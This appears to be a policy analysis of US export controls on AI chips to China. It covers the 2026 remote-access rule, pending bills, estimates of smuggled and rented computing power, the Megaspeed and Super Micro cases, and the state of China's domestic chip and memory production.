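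So far, H200 sales in China have been far below what Washington was ready to allow. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries reporting from Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by November. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, then said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China.

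Beijing's import policy is the most likely explanation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, over six times the quarter's licensed sales, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. If they all fall under the cap of one half, Nvidia must also have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s for use in the United States. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have already cleared the US restrictions, and the Chinese government is keeping them out of the mainland.

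### The remote-access rule

While Beijing held back imports, Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. BIS acted against this with the remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

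The title uses new terms because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI" in federal documents. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in the rule is an AI chip of the kind BIS already controlled, such as the H100.

Renting out computing power is still not an export, though some accounts say the rule treats remote access as one. The licence requirement applies to the chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer them if it knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The data centre can be anywhere, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restrictions as falling on data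 centres in the embargoed countries.

The rule can also apply to chips that left the United States years ago. In export law, a "transfer" includes a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country. Suppose a Thai firm bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers and now wants to rent them to a lab in Shanghai. The chips would stay where they are, but their use would change, so the Thai firm would need a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the firm that now holds the chips took no part in the original sale, or the chips are inside a foreign-made product.

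No such transfer occurs when a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre in Virginia, because those chips never left the country. The rule therefore seems not to cover American data centres, which makes it much narrower than a ban on remote access.

The threshold is 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s), which is less than half the roughly 32 million TPP of DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network and operate as one.

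A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. The chips would be of limited use for training one large model, because those at different sites could not exchange results fast enough. They would work much better for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copies and serve its own users. The rule is therefore better suited to BIS's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models than to limiting how widely Chinese companies can use them.

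BIS reviews these applications case by case, so it is more lenient towards a Chinese company that rents chips abroad than one that wants to own them there. The exemption for commercial recommender systems also allows for the overseas business of companies such as ByteDance. But chips used to pick videos for TikTok can also train a language model. A data centre operator that relies on the exemption will have to know what its customer is running, but cloud providers often don't know this and have promised their customers not to look.

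Operators whose data centres already provided this volume of computing power before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns vaguely of "future export restrictions" for those that miss the deadline, which would presumably cut them off from new chips. Morrison Foerster also finds that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

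### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule restricts chips by destination, regardless of who will use them. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips reach forbidden users through permitted buyers. Singapore, for instance, is home to Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

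Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one and wait. The exemption makes some sense as security policy because American officials can more easily inspect and punish American companies. It also gives those companies a considerable commercial advantage in five growing markets, whose governments probably see that as deliberate. An American company still needs the data-centre licence to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers from Malaysia.

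The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS has gone back to naming the places it worries about, whereas the Biden administration tried to cover every country at once. As Morrison Foerster explains, the new rule restored the earlier licence requirements, which covered China and several dozen other countries, and added the five new ones. Smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list, so BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. A third part of the rule, on foundries, limits how chip designers in countries that need a licence can get advanced chips made.

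### Bills in Congress

BIS wrote all these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a later administration could rewrite them as easily. Several bills would give BIS new powers or limit its freedom to relax the controls.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could require a licence for remote access itself, a power some people mistakenly think the November rule created. BIS could then act even if no chip had moved or changed use, and could in principle reach data centres in the United States. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It still needs to pass the Senate.

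The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines as strictly as the United States does. If they refuse, Washington would extend its own rules to their companies. The act's supporters want to stop Chinese plants from buying machines abroad that American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research may not sell them. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June starts from a similar premise, that the United States and its allies together hold the advantage in the equipment and software for making advanced chips.

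Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. BIS has few officers abroad to inspect data centres, so chips that report their approximate location would help it a good deal. But buyers may not want them. In July 2025, just after Washington had agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained back doors, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

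## How much restricted computing power reaches China anyway?

Chinese companies probably get enough restricted computing power to more than double what they would otherwise have, although the estimates are rough. Some of it arrives as smuggled chips. The rest is in other countries, and Chinese companies rent it remotely, which was mostly legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026. The estimates exclude the processor dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

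Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated as a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as more than two.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch thinks smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

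Epoch estimated smuggling at two points, where chips leave the legitimate supply chain and where they reach buyers in China. For the first estimate, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

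To estimate the total from the buyers' end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters have found dozens of dealers. Their sales vary widely, so Epoch allowed for anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The detection rate is the estimate's biggest weakness. Epoch allowed for 10 to 80 percent, and the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged smuggling, so the estimate could change a lot if either turned out to be smaller than claimed.

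Other researchers have reached similar figures:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They calculated that the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS 2025). Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, made the second estimate.

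The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS. An error in CNAS's work could have carried over to the other two.

### What customs records show

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses a different kind of evidence and reports a higher figure, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. By comparison, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the country. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so including them would raise the total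 computing power above that of 1.1 million H100s.

The published evidence consists of trade statistics. Chinese customs recorded servers arriving from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan recorded sending to China. A gap like this can arise without any crime, because Taiwan records a shipment's destination, while China records where the goods were made. If a Malaysian company buys a server from Taiwan and resells it to China, Taiwan logs an export to Malaysia and China logs an import from Taiwan. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence.

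Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. The Indonesian and Malaysian trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and the average rose sharply in 2026. That is far more than an ordinary server costs but about the price of one with eight of Nvidia's recent chips. They estimate that the trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026.

The price evidence is fairly strong because reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide what the chips are. The incentive to lie is outside China. In June 2026 Malaysian officials seized 72 servers described in their paperwork as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another falsely declared shipment that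 Malaysia stopped in October.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch may not disagree much, because SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year. Epoch equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $11 billion would buy about 620,000. Adding Epoch's 660,000 for earlier years gives almost 1.3 million, which is roughly comparable to 1.5 gigawatts of chips.

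But some of the $11 billion could be legal trade. Besides the ordinary servers, Nvidia's licensed H200s go from Taiwan to China through the United States, which would produce the same mismatch in the records. SemiAnalysis also sells this data and benefits from the attention a striking number attracts. It reserves many of the details for subscribers, including those on re-exports from the United States, which it believes are the largest source.

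Epoch found a similar pattern in trade from Malaysia to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the whole gap were AI servers, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's total.

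Records that name a specific chip show much less. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These records are solid evidence that the routes exist, but a poor measure of how much moves along them, because smugglers have good reason to leave the chip's name off the form.

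### Rented computing power

Rented chips are harder to count than smuggled ones because providers don't disclose who their customers are and investigators had little legal reason to look. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could only narrow the amount China rents to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper limit shows how much Chinese companies could have rented. King started with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for the leading American labs. That left about 9 million, but most serve customers outside China. The lower limit comes from press reports of particular deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. A ChinaTalk simulation produced an estimate of about 1 million.

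Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggling adds perhaps 660,000, and renting another 670,000 to 1 million. If these medians are right, more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies came through channels the controls failed to close or did not cover.

Much of the renting happens in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found solid evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips there. It thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too, but prefer other countries because American officials can monitor them more easily there. Chinese engineers describe this roughly as "train abroad, run at home", according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the growing risks of using Southeast Asian data centres.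 Training requires the best chips but serves few users, so it can happen anywhere, while a finished model can run on weaker chips in China.

Renting came to political attention in July 2026, according to the same article, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several tests. Renting the cluster would not in itself have been illegal at the time.

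Chinese companies rushed to reserve computing capacity abroad in early November, before the new rule came out, three unnamed people told Reuters (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Since then the market seems to have frozen. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

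Rhodium Group projected that the United States would have a twelvefold lead over China in computing power in 2027 if it stopped smuggling, enforced its limits on renting and withdrew the H200 licences. Without those steps the lead would be only sixfold, so smuggling, renting and licensed H200 sales would supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms that year.

### The Megaspeed affair

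Megaspeed, founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It became the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, buying $4.6 billion worth by late 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. C4ADS traced its ownership through several layers of companies and found that the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Megaspeed is under suspicion mainly because the reported chip counts don't match. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or with a lawful buyer, so Epoch's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

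*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Rhodium Group cites later reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly waited months to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

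"Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. It also doesn't include computing power that Chinese companies use legally by renting chips in data centers abroad.

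Hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November, the Commerce Department posted its decision to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) recounts. The companies now need a licence for anything subject to US export rules, which BIS will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a significant risk of diversion but does not state that any took place. The listing does not recover chips that Megaspeed already has.

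The reported pause is more worrying for the controls than the relationship is. If a supplier's lawyer could stall an investigation into one of its largest customers, access to officials matters more than the written rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

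### Huang's testimony

Newspapers published detailed investigations of the Chinese black market for AI chips in 2024. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, was therefore wrong when he told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He argued that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons, so nobody could slip one into a backpack. Tom's Hardware quoted the company making the same claim that year.

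He told the Senate Banking Committee something very different on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

His written testimony is more careful about Nvidia's responsibility. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. He also says he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so. But a lack of belief isn't enough under US export rules. A company counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. Whether Nvidia knew in this sense depends on what its staff thought about the missing chips, which Huang's statement doesn't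 address.

House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier. By the committees' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Those counts are high, but witnesses often answer this way in long interviews with lawyers present.

### Prosecutions

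In the biggest American case, prosecutors allege that people who worked with Super Micro's servers sold $2.5 billion worth to a front company that sent most of them on to China. Epoch estimates that the servers contained roughly 80,000 Nvidia chips. In the original indictment, prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth of the servers to China, in April and May 2025.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department added a Chinese executive to the case and connected it to Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The defendants allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left. The charges are unproven, and one defendant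 is awaiting trial.

This means Epoch may have counted some chips twice. In April it treated Megaspeed and the front company as separate because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers, but some of the missing Megaspeed chips may also be Super Micro chips.

The other American cases on Epoch's list are tiny by comparison:

- Hao Global: 1,776 H100s, which a plea deal indicates reached China
- ALX Solutions: about 1,600 H100-class chips
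- Janford Realtor: 400 A100s

Super Micro accounts for about 95 percent of the chips in these four cases. Singapore has separately brought charges over servers worth about $390 million, or roughly 15,600 H100s.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds that shell companies and false paperwork concealed the real buyer in four federal cases since 2025. BIS stopped shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before the indictment became public, so there may well be other large cases that only investigators know about today.

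### Inspectors and location checks

BIS is a small agency for enforcing these controls. Its 2025 budget of about $191 million covered every controlled product, not just chips, and the servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth 13 times as much. It reportedly had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia that year. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were installed eight to a server, that officer would have had 17,000 servers to check at that company alone. The replicas in the Super Micro case also suggest that an inspector who counts machines without testing them can wrongly conclude that none are missing.

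More officers would help, but many researchers and legislators would rather have the chips report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 4 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 400 kilometres away.

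Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A chip there would answer within a few milliseconds. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without extracting the key. Slow networks would cause some false alarms, which officials could check with a visit.

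The check works only if the chip has to respond. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. When Nvidia described similar monitoring software in December 2025, it was optional for customers, and a smuggler would not install it. A legal requirement would fix this for new chips, and exporters could treat any that stop responding as possibly diverted. The requirement would be harder to apply to the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China, since their owners have no reason to accept an update.

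Location checks also can't show who is renting a chip, because a chip in Johor reports the same position whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. For rentals, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends "Know Your Customer" checks, which would require cloud providers to verify who their customers are, as banks do. Large American providers could probably manage this, but a provider set up to serve Chinese customers in secret would file false names, so officials would still have to investigate who owns it.

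## How far has China's own chipmaking got under the controls?

By Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese companies will make AI chips in 2026 with the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 5 percent of what Nvidia will make. Output is growing, but it has relied on processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea that Chinese companies stockpiled, partly in breach of US rules, and both stockpiles are running out.

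### Counting Chinese chips

The market research firm IDC tracks how many AI chips each company ships in China. Reuters obtained IDC's figures, which appear in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
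| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |

The approximate figures are market shares multiplied by a total of about 2 million chips. IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 678,000. Licensed H200s can only be a small part, so the rest are presumably weaker cards, old stock or smuggled chips.

Huawei shipped about half of the Chinese chips in 2025, but Epoch AI puts its share of domestic computing power at about 80 percent, because its rivals' chips are much weaker on average. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. By the same conversion, the 800,000 chips Huawei made in 2025 are equivalent to about 570,000 H100s. The number of chips would therefore nearly double while their total computing power rose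 by only about half, because Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, is only half as fast as an H100, while the older 910C is about 80 percent as fast.

Other forecasts for 2026 are lower. DIGITIMES, in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end chips in total, just over half of them made by Huawei. Its definition is narrower than IDC's, since its growth rate implies only about 900,000 such chips in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese chips of all kinds. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) predicted that Huawei would make only about 300,000 chips in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign memory. Huawei shipped nearly twice that many in the first six months of 2026.

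Company targets are a worse guide to output. Cambricon aimed for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it probably shipped only about a fifth of that number in the first half of the year.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

The United States has barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. But in October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes machines for mining bitcoin. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and tightened its rules for foundries.

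By then Huawei had more than 2.9 million of the dies, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die.

The TSMC dies were enough for all the AI chips Huawei was estimated to ship in 2024 and 2025. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. However, the Chinese foundry SMIC made some of the dies Huawei used, and the exact split between SMIC and TSMC is unclear. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about the middle of 2026.

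They also believe that Huawei kept using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. If so, the foundry checks still have gaps, and SMIC has more capacity free for AI chips.

### Chipmaking without extreme ultraviolet light

SMIC now has to make most of Huawei's dies, with older machines than TSMC's. A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It therefore uses ASML's immersion machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through a thin film of liquid to sharpen the image.

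SMIC exposes the wafer several times to make finer lines than these machines can print in one exposure. It prints and etches some of the lines, then prints others in the gaps. Every extra pass takes machine time, raises the cost and creates another chance of misalignment.

Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20 percent, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to remain about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030.

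Defects are a particular problem for AI chips because the dies are large. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. The formula gives 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its new chip, even though this reduced its speed. Actual yields may be higher, since a chipmaker can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest.

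Even with poor yields, SMIC can make many dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that its advanced production lines could supply enough dies for over 5 million Huawei 910Cs in 2026 if they made nothing else. For now, the lack of EUV machines limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number.

### Chinese lithography machines

Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun producing its own immersion lithography machines for limited commercial use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the manufacturer planned about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. An earlier Chinese machine that SMIC has been testing resembles one that ASML introduced in 2008. The new machines still need many parts from Japan, and nobody has published their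 speed or accuracy. They have added little to China's chip production so far, but 20 machines a year would start to make a difference to it if they work.

EUV is much further off. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts. Each part of the wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long to expose it. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine.

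A more complete prototype in Shenzhen has generated EUV light since early 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially useful machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

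Until Chinese machines improve, SMIC will depend on the ASML machines it already has. The MATCH Act would ban both the sale and the servicing of immersion machines for SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers. Some plants are preparing for this by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market. A servicing ban could do more short-term damage than a sales ban, because it would affect every advanced production line in China.

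### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a tighter limit on how many chips China can make. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced restrictions on selling HBM to China, but it gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to Patel and colleagues. Other purchases brought China's total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

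China's best hope of making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT is good at making ordinary memory, and *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that it started mass production of its fifth generation in September. HBM is harder because CXMT has to stack at least eight thin dies, any of which can crack or bond badly. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 35 percent of the company's HBM dies work and that 70 percent of those survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25 percent.

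CXMT also has little financial reason to expand HBM production quickly. A wafer holds over three times as much ordinary memory as HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory extremely profitable. Wang and colleagues think CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. Digital Today reports a plan for 60,000 wafers a month.

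*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. But Huawei was shipping what it calls its own HBM, without saying who made it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will go into about 240,000 Ascend chips this year. That estimate may therefore be too high, unless CXMT or its smaller rival XMC is the unnamed supplier.

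Foreign HBM still reaches China illicitly. Patel and colleagues report that distributors shipped HBM to China on chips that did not work, apparently to use the exemption for memory packaged with a processor. According to Wang and colleagues, companies in other countries also send partly assembled products. Chinese buyers can remove the memory from these products and put it on their own chips.

The shortage eased in 2026 mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably needs no HBM. It seems to use memory closer to the kind used in phones, which CXMT can make in large quantities. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up half of Huawei's output this year. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's, but this matters less when a model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data, than when it writes the answer. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower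 memory as unsuitable for leading models, which helps explain why their forecast was too low.

China's memory production could grow a lot by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Chinese companies use 600,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of that year, and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

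### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The table compares the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US rules, and by how fast they can read from memory. The 910C's TPP is approximate and based on Epoch AI's conversion to H100s.

| Chip | Introduced | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
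| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |

The B300 has almost seven times the TPP of either Ascend 950. Even the H200, which Washington is now willing to license for China, has about twice as much as either Ascend. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow to about 17.5 times next year as Nvidia moves to newer chips.

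Huawei comes closer to Nvidia on memory speed. Its 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300, so if it costs about half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, buyers get about the same memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's advantage is probably larger in practice than on these measures, because its CUDA software is more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

Huawei wants to introduce a new Ascend chip every year and has brought the 960DT forward by nine months, to early 2027, according to Ma. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to need until late 2028 to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. Alibaba's newest chip, the Zhenwu V900, is three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026), but that gives little indication of how it would perform against Nvidia's chips.

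Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips, about five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a rack of Nvidia's GB200s but used nearly four times as much electricity, so each calculation took more than twice as much energy. Huawei's customers may accept this because China has plenty of electricity, but they still have to buy many more chips.

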